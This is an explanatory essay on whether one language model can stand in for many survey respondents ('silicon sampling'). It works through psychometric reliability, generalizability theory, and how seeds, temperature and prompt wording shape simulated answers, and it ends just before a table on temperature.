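# Can one language model stand in for a population of distinct individuals?

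## What would it mean for one model to stand in for many people?

Silicon sampling means using a language model to answer surveys in place of, or alongside, human respondents. In the simplest version, a research team gives one model the same questionnaire 1,000 times and reports the completed forms as a sample of 1,000 respondents. Teams that want more variety give the model a different description of a person each time. Each completed form, filled in by a model asked to answer as a person, is a simulated respondent.

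The appeal of using one model to simulate many people is mostly practical. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the cost of human samples, the difficulty of making them representative, and nonresponse. It argues that simulation is already good enough for pilot studies and exploratory work, but lists the lack of human-like diversity among the method's five main challenges.

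Whether 1,000 completed survey forms count as 1,000 respondents depends on why the forms differ. In a human survey, many of the differences arise because different people filled in the forms. When one model fills in every form, the differences come from the prompt text and a random number generator.

### How a model produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software then picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) illustrates these probabilities with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home".

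Suppose an item (one question in a survey) offers five answers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.20. One run, meaning one generation from a given prompt, yields one number. A thousand runs yield roughly 20 ones, 80 twos, 200 threes, 500 fours and 200 fives. The five probabilities already determine these expected counts, so repeating the run adds only random sampling variation. Any variation between runs has to come from outside the model because, as *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (van Rooyen, 2026) points out, a model with fixed weights is a deterministic function of its input and has no trial-to-trial variability of its own.

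Researchers commonly vary a model's answers in three ways. A persona prompt describes the person the model should answer as, in anything from "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" to the transcript of a long interview. It changes the input, so it can change the probability of each answer. The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. It determines which answer the software draws in a run but doesn't change the probabilities. Temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities the model has already computed, making the draw more random when it is high and less random when it is low. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely word, so 1,000 runs of the same prompt should return identical answers.

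### Where silicon sampling came from

Argyle and colleagues, a group of political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, introduced the term. Their model was GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, so their results are now history, but the design is still the standard one. They began from a problem of weighting. The people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of any electorate, and a model trained on their text inherits the imbalance. A model may nevertheless have learned how people of a given background tend to vote, even if it has the wrong mix of backgrounds. The remedy was to take the backgrounds from a real survey. With V for the vote and B for the background, the estimate is

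P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the model supplies the first factor and a representative human sample supplies the second.

The human sample came from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each participant in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves, the team wrote a short first-person backstory from up to ten facts, including race, age, gender, ideology, party and church attendance. They then recorded the probability that GPT-3 would complete "In 2016, I voted for..." with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. In this part of the work, they counted a Republican probability above 0.50 as a Republican vote instead of drawing a completion at random.

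GPT-3's simulated Republican vote share was 39.1% in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the survey. The simulated and survey shares were 43.2% and 47.7% in 2016, and 47.2% and 41.2% in 2020. The simulated vote matched the reported one for 85 to 89% of individuals. Party affiliation accounted for much of this agreement, which was 97% for strong partisans but only 53 to 62% for pure independents, where a coin toss would give about 50%.

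Two further studies tested the model on more than votes. In one, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats or Republicans, and 2,873 human judges thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, compared with 61.7% of the lists that people had in fact written. In the other, the team gave the model a participant's real answers to eleven of twelve questions from the 2016 survey and had it predict the remaining answer. They then compared how strongly pairs of questions were associated in the human and simulated data. The average difference was 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1.

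Argyle and colleagues defined "algorithmic fidelity" as the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in human subpopulations. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the generated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the respondent's background from the answers. The answers should also follow naturally from the prompt and show the same patterns of association as human data. None of the four requires a simulated respondent to match the person whose backstory it received. The team said explicitly that they did not expect such a match in their closed-ended answers and did not evaluate it, though later users of the method have not always been as careful about this distinction.

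*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) proposes the "Turing Experiment", in which a model tries to reproduce the results of a published human study. This requires simulating a representative sample of participants, whereas Alan Turing's original test requires a machine to imitate only one arbitrary person.

### One individual or a population?

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 forms contain a yes to a yes-or-no question. A crowd of 600 people who hold the view and 400 who reject it could produce that count, and so could 1,000 flips of a single weighted coin that lands on yes 60% of the time. If the question were asked again, most of the people would repeat their answers, but a second round of flips would match the first only about 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The total would stay near 600 in both cases, so asking each question once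 is not enough to distinguish the crowd from the coin.

Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, raised the same issue about GPT-4. Is it one individual whose answers to a prompt vary somewhat, or are its probabilities a population from which each run draws one person? They found that earlier work had taken both views, and they took both themselves in different experiments. Several of the same researchers returned to the question in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025; last revised May 2026). They report that there is still no consensus and object to settling the question ad hoc, because a psychological test needs a defined population before anyone can calibrate it.

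The case for a population starts from the training data. Millions of people wrote the text, and a model that predicts it well has to predict what all of them would write. Argyle and colleagues' core assumption is that the model's output comes from a combination of many distributions and that the right prompt selects among them. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a model as a simulator that maintains a distribution of characters and narrows it as a conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which a chatbot asked to "think of an object" keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones without settling on an object. If the player asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the same answers equally well. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is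 a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) gives a more formal version of the population view. It treats the model as a call centre with a hidden pool of real people, drawn at random from the public, one of whom answers each call.

But there is evidence that a model asked the same thing repeatedly tends to give the same answer. When Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a personality questionnaire without personas, the answers to most items did not vary at temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. Those are 2023 models, but a more recent experiment had a similar result. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, Brousse and Radpour (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from late 2024, rate people's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". All 2,400 of its ratings for the "only" sentences were the maximum of 5, while human participants averaged 4.31.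 Brousse and Radpour concluded that variation across runs is noise around a single fixed judgment.

Models also differ from one another much as individuals do. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) collected 74.9 million word ratings from ten open-weight models, on scales such as how emotional, concrete or moral a word is. On average, 16.9% of the variation came from a model's own lasting way of rating particular words, beyond what the models shared and any general tendency to rate high or low. This is good evidence that each model has a character of its own, but weaker evidence that it has only one. The analysis assumes each model is one respondent and treats differences between its repeated ratings as noise, and the prompts contained no personas.

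Part of the disagreement may arise because the two views describe different kinds of model. Shanahan and colleagues mainly had base models in mind, which are trained only to predict text. Most people now use post-trained models, which are trained further to be helpful assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that the first stage of training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users then mostly talk to. On this account, the population view suits a base model, and the one-individual view suits a post-trained model without a persona prompt. It is less clear what happens when a persona prompt asks a post-trained model to be someone else, which is the usual case in silicon sampling. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

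A pollster who finds 60% support among 1,000 randomly chosen people reports a margin of error of about three percentage points. If 1,000 runs of one prompt also give 60% support, the calculated margin is the same, but it only measures how close that result is likely to be to the model's own probability of expressing support. That probability could still be far from public opinion, and even a million runs would not bring it closer.

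### Three levels of success

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which a simulation can match human answers, and a simulation can succeed at one level and fail at another. The least demanding is matching the average human answer to each item. The next is matching the spread and shape of the distribution of answers. The most demanding is matching particular people, so that someone who answers higher than average in life also does so in the simulation, and by a similar amount.

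In the toy example below, four people answer one item on a scale from 1 to 5. One simulation gives everybody the average answer. Another produces the right set of answers but assigns them to the wrong people.

| | Human answer | Same answer for all | Human answers, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Chloe | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 |
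| Standard deviation | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Average error per person | – | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Shuffling leaves the average and the spread unchanged, and a chart of the shuffled answers would look identical to a chart of the human ones. But the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero, so knowing Ana's simulated answer doesn't help in guessing her real one. The bottom row shows that the simulation that gives everyone the same answer has the smaller error per person, although it contains no information about any individual. A low average error is therefore poor evidence that a simulation has captured individuals, unless it is also lower than the error from predicting the item's average for everyone.

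Few studies have checked whether one model can stand in for distinct individuals. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply simulated respondents and found that 35 tested only the averages and 11 also tested the spread. Six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions. All six used an average error or agreement score on which a constant prediction can also do well, and none reported a constant prediction as a baseline.

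They also re-scored the GPT-3 predictions that Argyle and colleagues had released for the 2016 election survey, using four items with ordered answer scales and 4,256 participants. The predictions varied almost as much as the human answers, with a typical standard deviation 0.99 times the human one. But they accounted for only about 11% of the variation in how people departed from the average answer, and predicting the average for everyone gave a smaller error. These results show how far apart the second and third levels can be in real data. They do not contradict the original paper, which made no claim about individuals on these items.

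### Three tests of distinct individuals

The levels compare a simulation with human data. A separate question is whether the simulated respondents are distinct individuals, regardless of whom they resemble. A novelist's characters are distinct individuals in this sense, even though none of them exists. Simulated respondents must pass three tests to count as distinct individuals.

Each simulated respondent should differ from the others. This is the easiest test to pass, since a high enough temperature will make almost any set of completed questionnaires differ. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still failed it on some questionnaires, where their answers did not vary.

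Each respondent should also give consistent answers when asked again. In a simulation, rerunning the same prompt with the same seed doesn't test this, because it should reproduce the answer exactly whether or not the simulated person has stable opinions. A fair test keeps whatever is supposed to define the person, usually the persona prompt, and changes what should not matter, such as the seed. People don't always repeat their answers either, so the sensible benchmark is how often they do. Psychometricians combine this test with the previous one by splitting the total variation in answers into variance components, the shares that come from persons, items and repeated askings.

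Finally, a respondent's answers to related questions should fit together. Suppose 60% of people call themselves outgoing and 60% say they enjoy parties. Among real people, these will largely be the same 60%. If software draws the two answers independently, only 36% of the simulated respondents will say yes to both, and 48% will say yes to one and no to the other, even though each item has the correct average and spread. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues found a cruder failure, in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree with opposite statements, such as that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) describes a related problem with groups. Real survey figures for subgroups add up to the figure for the whole because both describe the same people, but a model's answers for a group and for its parts need not.

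The result of this last test depends on how the team administers the questionnaire. If the model receives all the items in one conversation, it bases later answers partly on earlier ones, so the answers can form a coherent profile without any lasting person behind them. A new conversation with the same persona prompt may then produce a different but equally coherent profile. If each item gets a separate conversation, any remaining connection between the answers has to come from the persona prompt or the model's own fixed tendencies. In the twelve-question study by Argyle and colleagues, the model saw a real participant's other eleven answers each time, so the study measured associations between human answers and one simulated answer. It did not test whether twelve answers generated by the model alone would fit together like one person's.

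## How do psychometricians separate differences between people from noise?

Psychometrics is the study of how to measure abilities, attitudes and other traits that nobody can observe directly. People who take the same test twice rarely get exactly the same score, so psychometricians had to separate real differences between people from random variation long before language models existed. They do this by measuring each person more than once, each time changing things that should not affect the result.

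### True scores and errors

The oldest formal approach, classical test theory, treats an observed score as the sum of a true score and an error:

X = T + E.

A person's "true score" is the average score they would get over endless repetitions of the measurement, not a hidden fact about what they are really like (Lee and Harris, 2025, *Reliability in Educational Measurement*). The error is the difference between one score and that average.

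A researcher who can see a model's answer probabilities can calculate a simulated respondent's true score and error variance without any runs. In the earlier example, where the model gave the answer 4 half the time, the true score is 3.78, the average over endless runs. The error variance, meaning the average squared size of the errors, is 0.85. With people, and with models whose probabilities are not available, researchers have to estimate both quantities from repeated answers.

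Since errors in this model are unrelated to true scores, the variances add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(T) + σ²(E).

The first term on the right is the between-person variance, which comes from lasting differences between respondents. The second is the within-person variance, which is the variation in a single respondent's answers when they answer again. Reliability is the between-person share of the total variance, σ²(T) / σ²(X).

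If each person answers only once, we can estimate the total variance but not how much of it is between people and how much is within each person. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the crowd and the coin from the earlier example both have a variance of 0.24. All of this variance is between-person for the crowd, giving a reliability of 1, and within-person for the coin, giving a reliability of 0. Any mixture of the two could also give 0.24, and a larger sample would not show which mixture produced it.

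A second round of answers helps separate differences between people from noise. If the errors in the two rounds are independent, a person's two answers share only the true score, so the correlation between the rounds equals the reliability. That correlation would be 1 for the crowd and about 0 for the coin.

### An example worked by hand

Three personas answer one item on a 7-point scale, in four runs each.

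| Persona | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |

A researcher with only the first run would find a variance of 1 between the personas, while one with only the last run would find 4.33. Neither figure shows how much of the difference between personas would persist across runs.

The calculation starts with two mean squares, one between personas and one within them. The personas' averages differ from the overall average of 5 by 0, −1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. Multiplying by 4 (the number of runs) and dividing by 2 (the number of personas minus one) gives a between-persona mean square of 4. The squared differences between each answer and its own persona's average add up to 6. Dividing by 9 (twelve answers minus three averages) gives a within-persona mean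 square of 0.667.

The within-persona mean square is already an estimate of the variance between runs. The between-persona mean square is not yet an estimate of the variance between personas, because chance would make four-run averages differ even if all three personas had the same true score. Its expected value is the run variance plus four times the persona variance. Subtracting the noise and dividing by four gives the persona component:

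σ²(persona) = (4 − 0.667) / 4 = 0.833.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the persona component's share of the total:

ICC = σ²(persona) / [σ²(persona) + σ²(run)] = 0.833 / (0.833 + 0.667) = 0.56.

A little over half of the variation in single answers comes from lasting differences between the personas. Averaging four runs divides the run variance by four, which raises the reliability to 0.833 / (0.833 + 0.167) = 0.83.

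Studies of language models report both kinds of figure. *PTCBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models' personality traits stay stable across contexts, distinguishes the reliability of one measurement from that of an average of several. In silicon sampling, each simulated respondent usually answers once, so the relevant figure in the example is the single-measurement reliability of 0.56. With enough runs, the reliability of the average would approach 1 however noisy the single answers were, as long as the personas differed at all.

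Three personas are also far too few for a real study, because the standard 95% confidence interval for this ICC runs from about 0.01 to 0.98.

### More than one kind of error

Classical test theory treats a score as a true score plus a single error term. But a simulated respondent's answer may change with the random seed, the wording of the persona prompt or the preceding question, and these sources of variation need different remedies. Generalizability theory splits the error by source and estimates the size of each part. Cronbach, Gleser and Rajaratnam had largely completed the theory's basic form in technical reports by 1961, according to Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003).

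*An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025), a teaching module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education, uses a writing test to introduce the theory's terms. The object of measurement is whatever the scores should tell apart, here the students. A facet is a feature of the measurement that could acceptably have been different, such as the essay question or the rater.

In a crossed design, every student answers every question and every rater reads every essay. If each student gets different questions, the questions are nested within students, and a low score could mean either a weak student or a hard set of questions. Crossed designs are generally better because they let researchers tell such explanations apart.

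The analysis has two stages. A generalizability study, or G study, varies the facets and estimates a variance component for each source of variation. A decision study, or D study, uses those components to predict, without new data, how reliable other designs would be, such as one with twice as many raters and half as many questions.

Lee and Harris stress that investigators have to decide what counts as a repetition, and that no choice is right for every purpose. In silicon sampling, this choice determines whether the effects of a prompt's phrasing count as part of the person or as error. They count as part of the person if a repetition is another run of exactly the same prompt, and as error if it is a run of any prompt that describes the same person. The broader definition seems closer to what most users want, since a real person doesn't change when a researcher rewrites their description.

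### Persons, items and runs

Suppose a set of respondents answers several items several times. The full model for the answer of person p to item i on repetition r is

X(pir) = μ + p + i + r + pi + pr + ir + pir,e.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average of all answers |
| p | How much higher or lower this person answers across all items and repetitions |
| i | How much higher or lower everyone answers this item |
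| r | How much higher or lower everyone answers on this repetition |
| pi | The person-by-item signal: a lasting tendency to answer this item differently from what the person's and the item's averages would suggest |
| pr | How much higher or lower this person answers on this repetition, across items |
| ir | How much higher or lower everyone answers this item on this repetition |
| pir,e | Everything left over, including chance |

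In a human survey, each repetition is an occasion that people share. A scandal between two waves of interviews could lower everyone's trust in politicians, which would show up in the ir term. With a model, the second run for persona A has no such link to the second run for persona B, so the r and ir terms can be dropped. The pr term matters when the model fills in the whole questionnaire in one conversation, because one high answer early on may raise the later ones, a shift that comes from the conversation rather than the persona.

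The generalizability coefficient gives the reliability of a person's average over n(i) items and n(r) runs:

G = σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + σ²(pi)/n(i) + σ²(pr)/n(r) + σ²(pir,e)/(n(i) × n(r))].

The item component is missing from the denominator because an item that lowers everyone's score doesn't change who scores higher than whom. If the level of the scores matters as well as their ranking, the dependability coefficient, Φ, is the better choice. It adds the remaining components to the denominator, each divided by the number of conditions its effect is averaged over.

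This formula treats the person-by-item signal as error. That makes sense for a test of extraversion, where the items are interchangeable samples of one trait. It makes less sense for an opinion survey, since someone's view on taxes isn't a noisy measurement of their view on immigration. The person-by-item signal is then part of what makes the person distinct, and it belongs in the numerator. For single answers to a fixed set of items, the coefficient becomes

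[σ²(p) + σ²(pi)] / [σ²(p) + σ²(pi) + σ²(pr) + σ²(pir,e)].

According to NCME, this form is equivalent to ordinary test–retest reliability when applied to the average over a fixed test. The choice of form can have a large effect, because in the human survey that Ahn and colleagues analysed, the person-by-item signal was about 8.5 times as large as the person component.

Measuring that signal takes at least two runs for each combination of persona and item, because with only one run, a surprising answer could be a lasting quirk or a chance draw. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, describes the same problem in benchmarks, where one graded answer isn't enough to tell a model's special strength on a question from a lucky guess. The three-persona example has a related weakness because it uses only one item, so its persona component of 0.833 combines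 the p and pi terms.

Estimating the components of the full model follows the same logic of subtracting what noise alone would produce. For a fully crossed design, the formula in Smith, Kline and Kline's *GeneralizIT* (2024), which presents a Python package for these analyses, is

σ²(p) = [MS(p) − MS(pi) − MS(pr) + MS(pir)] / (n(i) × n(r)),

where MS stands for a mean square. Researchers can also fit a mixed-effects model, which copes better with missing answers.

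### What a second wording can reveal

All twelve answers in the example came from one wording of each persona prompt. Suppose the researcher now describes the same three people in different words and runs each new prompt four times.

| Persona | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose also that the answers vary as much from run to run as before. The second wording gives the same three averages, but A and B have swapped places. The mean squares are now 6 for personas, 2 for the persona-by-wording interaction and 0.667 for runs, which gives

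σ²(persona × wording) = (2 − 0.667) / 4 = 0.333

σ²(persona) = (6 − 2) / 8 = 0.5.

The original persona component of 0.833 has split into 0.5 for the persona and 0.333 for how the wording happened to affect each persona. As a measure of the persona, the average of four runs with one wording has a reliability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.333 + 0.167) = 0.50, not the 0.83 it seemed to have. More runs with that wording could not raise the reliability above 0.60, but four runs with a different wording each would give 0.67.

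This example is invented, but the problem also occurs in practice. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated personas' answers vary systematically between prompts that mean the same thing, and proposes a statistical test that allows for this variation.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on generalizability theory, adds the choice of model as another facet. Here the models grade texts instead of answering as people. The objects of measurement are 120 written requests in which learners of English ask a professor for more time. Each of three models grades every request five times under each of four wordings of the instructions, which gives 7,200 ratings. Kishore simulated the data from known variances, so the figures illustrate the method and don't describe any real model.

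The usual check is whether repeated runs agree. Here, runs with the same wording and the same model agree very well, at 0.91 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When other wordings and models count as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating falls to 0.74.

| Wordings | Models | Runs of each combination | Ratings per text | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
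| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

Adding runs is the least effective way to reduce error in this example. Kishore's variance components imply that reliability with one wording and one model could never exceed about 0.80, however many runs were added. The largest source of error is disagreement between models in how they rank the texts, which accounts for 9.5% of the variance, compared with 6.7% for differences between runs. A low temperature would make the runs agree more closely but would not remove the differences between wordings and models.

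The choice of model also mattered most in a real safety benchmark that Messing (2026) analysed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three other models judged the safety of answers from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek Chat v3.1. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Wording may well matter more when it describes a person than when it sets out a grading task, so these proportions may not carry over to silicon sampling.

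### A design for simulated respondents

Messing recommends starting with a small pilot study that varies everything likely to matter, because one or two facets usually accounted for most of the variance in his applications. For simulated respondents, a pilot could cross 50 personas with six wordings, two question orders and three models, and run each combination twice, for a total of 3,600 conversations. If each conversation contains the same 20 items, the researcher gets 72,000 answers from which to estimate the variance components and decide what the main study can leave out.

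Leaving out a facet means using only one condition of it. NCME calls this "the problem of one." The facet's effects are still in the data, but they are mixed with other effects.

| If the study uses only one... | ...then |
|---|---|
| Run | Chance draws pass for lasting opinions about particular items |
| Wording | The effects of phrasing pass for personality |
| Item | A general tendency to answer high looks the same as a view on that item |
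| Question order | The influence of earlier questions passes for a stable view |
| Model | The model's own bias is a constant, and its peculiar reading of each persona passes for the persona |

Ideally, every persona should be written in the same set of formats, such as a first-person biography, a list of facts and a third-person description. The researcher can then separate a format's effect on all personas from its effect on particular ones, which isn't possible if a model writes a unique backstory for each persona. The versions also have to describe the same person, because adding a fact changes the persona. Kishore suggests six to ten paraphrases and asks two experts to confirm that they are equivalent before data collection.

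Question order matters only when several items share a conversation. The order of the answer options deserves the same attention. Messing cites evidence that small changes in option order moved models by up to eight places in the rankings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

The error from using a single model is harder to fix with more data. Suppose the model in the three-persona example answers one point too high for everyone. Subtracting 1 from all twelve answers would correct the bias, but both mean squares would stay the same, and so would the ICC of 0.56. The calculation therefore can't detect the bias, however many runs it includes. Messing shows that adding items narrows the usual confidence interval without reducing the error from the choice of model or prompt, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the right answer as the study grows.

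Adding models shows how much the result depends on which model is used, though a few models give only a rough estimate. With three models, Kishore estimated the variance in how severely they graded at 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An analyst can instead treat the models as fixed, which raises the coefficient for four wordings and three models from 0.93 to 0.98 but limits the claim to those three models. Neither analysis would detect a bias that all the models share.

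### Why the same analysis needs human data

A large persona component shows that the model's answers differ consistently between personas, but not that people who fit those descriptions would differ in the same way. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable, as Stanford AIMS Lab points out, but it isn't accurate. A model that turned every description into a caricature would also be reliable, and its persona component would probably be larger than that of a realistic simulation.

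The size of the component also depends on which personas the researcher chooses. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona accounted for 92.3% of the variance in models' self-reports, but the personas differed by design in how strongly they showed symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Very different personas will produce a large component even if the model misses every subtler difference between people.

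Another weakness of the ICC is that it can rise without any change in the personas. If a temperature of zero made A always answer 5, B always 4 and C always 6, the run variance would disappear and the ICC would rise from 0.56 to 1, even though the personas would be no further apart than before. A study should therefore report the variance components as well as their ratio.

Kishore's artificial data show how a bias can be counted as signal. The simulated models, unlike the simulated human raters, gave higher grades to longer texts. Their combined ratings still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and met the usual standards for agreement. Only a direct test for an effect of length revealed the bias, although a parallel analysis of the human ratings gave a hint of it, with a variance between texts of 0.871 for the humans and 1.089 for the models.

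The equivalent for simulated respondents is to have real people answer the same items twice and estimate the same variance components. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, use a version of this comparison, basing each of 14,000 simulated respondents on one participant in the European Social Survey so that the personas were as varied as the people. They expressed both groups' variances in units of human variance. The facts in the persona prompt accounted for 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variance in the answers of GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as in the participants' answers, an excess that would have looked like a success without the human figures.

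Simulated respondents can also be less consistent than people. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found that common ways of making a Qwen model's answers more varied reduced test–retest reliability to 33–59% of the human level.

The comparison is inexact because a person's second interview differs from a model's second run. People may look more consistent because they remember what they said, or less consistent because they have changed their minds. A model starts each run with no memory of the last. Even if every component matched the human value, the simulation could still be wrong about individuals, because shuffling complete sets of answers between participants leaves all the components unchanged.

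## Do random seeds and temperature create different individuals?

The easiest way to turn one model into 1,000 simulated respondents is to keep the prompt the same and change the seed. But a seed can represent a distinct person only if something about it carries over from one question to the next. Nothing carries over if each question gets its own conversation and its own random numbers. This follows from how sampling works, so it can be shown without data.

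### Separate questions, separate random numbers

Changing the seed leaves the answer probabilities as they were and changes only the draw. If the software uses fresh random numbers for each item, the number behind seed 17's answer on taxes carries no information about the number behind its answer on immigration. Writing X(s,i) and X(s,j) for the answers of seed s to two different items,

Cov[X(s,i), X(s,j)] = 0.

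The between-person component is the average covariance between a respondent's answers to different items, so it is zero if we treat each seed as a person. The person-by-item signal is also zero, because asking the same question again draws a new random number unrelated to the old one. All the variation between seeds is therefore within-person variance.

In a real sample of 1,000 seeds, the estimated correlation between two items will typically be about 0.03 above or below zero.

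The difference from a human sample becomes obvious when a researcher averages many items into one score. Suppose each item has a variance of 0.60 and people's answers to any two items correlate at 0.3.

| Items in the score | Standard deviation of scores, people | Standard deviation of scores, seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Answers from people and from runs of the model with different seeds vary equally on a single item. Over a long questionnaire, people's overall scores still differ, but the runs' scores all end up close to the model's average.

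In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested the derivation on multiple-choice and maths questions. Five small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, answered sets of questions 30 to 100 times, with a new seed for every answer. Ali then looked for questions that a model tended to get right on the same passes and wrong on the others. None of the twelve data sets showed a detectable pattern of this kind. The test could easily have missed a link between a few questions. It was better at finding a weak tendency shared by all the questions in a set, which it detected in 47% of simulations with 43 questions and in every simulation with 173.

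### When all the questions share a conversation

The derivation fails if all the items share a conversation, because earlier answers then influence later ones.

In the earlier example, 60% of respondents call themselves outgoing and 60% say they enjoy parties. Suppose that both items are asked in one conversation, and that the chance of a yes to parties is 90% after a yes to outgoing and 15% after a no. Then 60% of runs still produce a yes to parties (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). But only 12% of runs give mismatched answers, compared with 48% when each item is asked in a separate conversation, and the correlation between the items is 0.75 instead of zero. With enough items, such a run could look very much like one coherent person.

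That person exists only in the transcript. To interview the same respondent the next day, a researcher would have to paste the old transcript into the new prompt, where it would serve as a persona prompt.

Asking all the questions in one conversation lets a model keep its answers consistent but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open-weight models, all now outdated, a 57-item questionnaire about personal values in one session. In people, some values go together, such as independence and a taste for novelty, while others conflict. With no instructions beyond the questionnaire's own, the models tended either to give almost the same answers every time or to answer items about the same value inconsistently.

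A short value prompt, which told the model to answer as someone with a particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws, worked much better. Rozen and colleagues turned the correlations between values into a map and measured its distance from the human map, with zero meaning a perfect match. At a temperature of 0.7, the distance was 0.44 to 0.88 without the value prompt and 0.10 to 0.22 with it. At a temperature of zero, the value prompt did about as well (0.10 to 0.23), so the coherence came from the prompt and needed almost no randomness. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) also found human-like correlations between values in populations simulated with value prompts.

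### When separate questions share a seed

The other exception is a technical accident that can make a seed look like a person. If a script uses each respondent's number as the seed and restarts the random number generator for every question, respondent 17 gets the same random numbers for every question, even though the questions are in separate conversations.

Ali explains that in the software he used, the generator produces a random number for each possible token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks the token whose probability divided by its random number is largest. A seed that favours the token "B" therefore favours it in every question where the answer comes at the same point in the text. The answers to each question still come out in the right proportions, but answers to different questions are no longer independent.

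In the extreme case, two items have the same answer probabilities. The sampling rule then makes every seed give the same answer to both, so the correlation is 1 instead of zero. If the items are "I enjoy parties" and "I prefer to be alone", some seeds will produce "strongly agree" for both. Such a respondent might even pass a retest, since the same seed would often give the same answer to a reworded question. Changing the order of the answer options would expose the problem, because the preference is for a letter or number, not for the opinion it stands for.

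Ali produced this effect on purpose with Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from 2024. He measured the strongest pattern shared between questions by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, which should stay below about 2.69 if the answers are independent. It reached 10.0 when all the questions in a pass used the same seed. The questions grouped mainly by the letter of their correct answer. The share of A, B, C and D answers varied 11.8 times as much from pass to pass as expected by chance, compared with 1.03 times when every answer had its own seed. The total number of correct answers per pass did not reveal the problem, because a seed that made "B" more likely led to more correct answers on some questions and fewer on others, which cancelled out.

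Some researchers reuse random numbers deliberately. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) does so to make a model's responses more consistent with one another, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) does so to compare different models under the same source of randomness. Both uses are sensible, but in silicon sampling, reusing random numbers would create false between-person variation. Ali's remedy is to give every answer its own seed.

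### What temperature changes

Before the software draws an answer, the model gives each possible token a score, z. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, state the usual formula for turning these scores into probabilities at temperature T:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(k)/T),

where the sum runs over all the possible tokens. An equivalent recipe is to raise each probability at temperature 1 to the power 1/T and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. As T grows without limit, every token becomes equally likely.

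The table applies this to an item with five answers, assuming that the model chooses only among those five.

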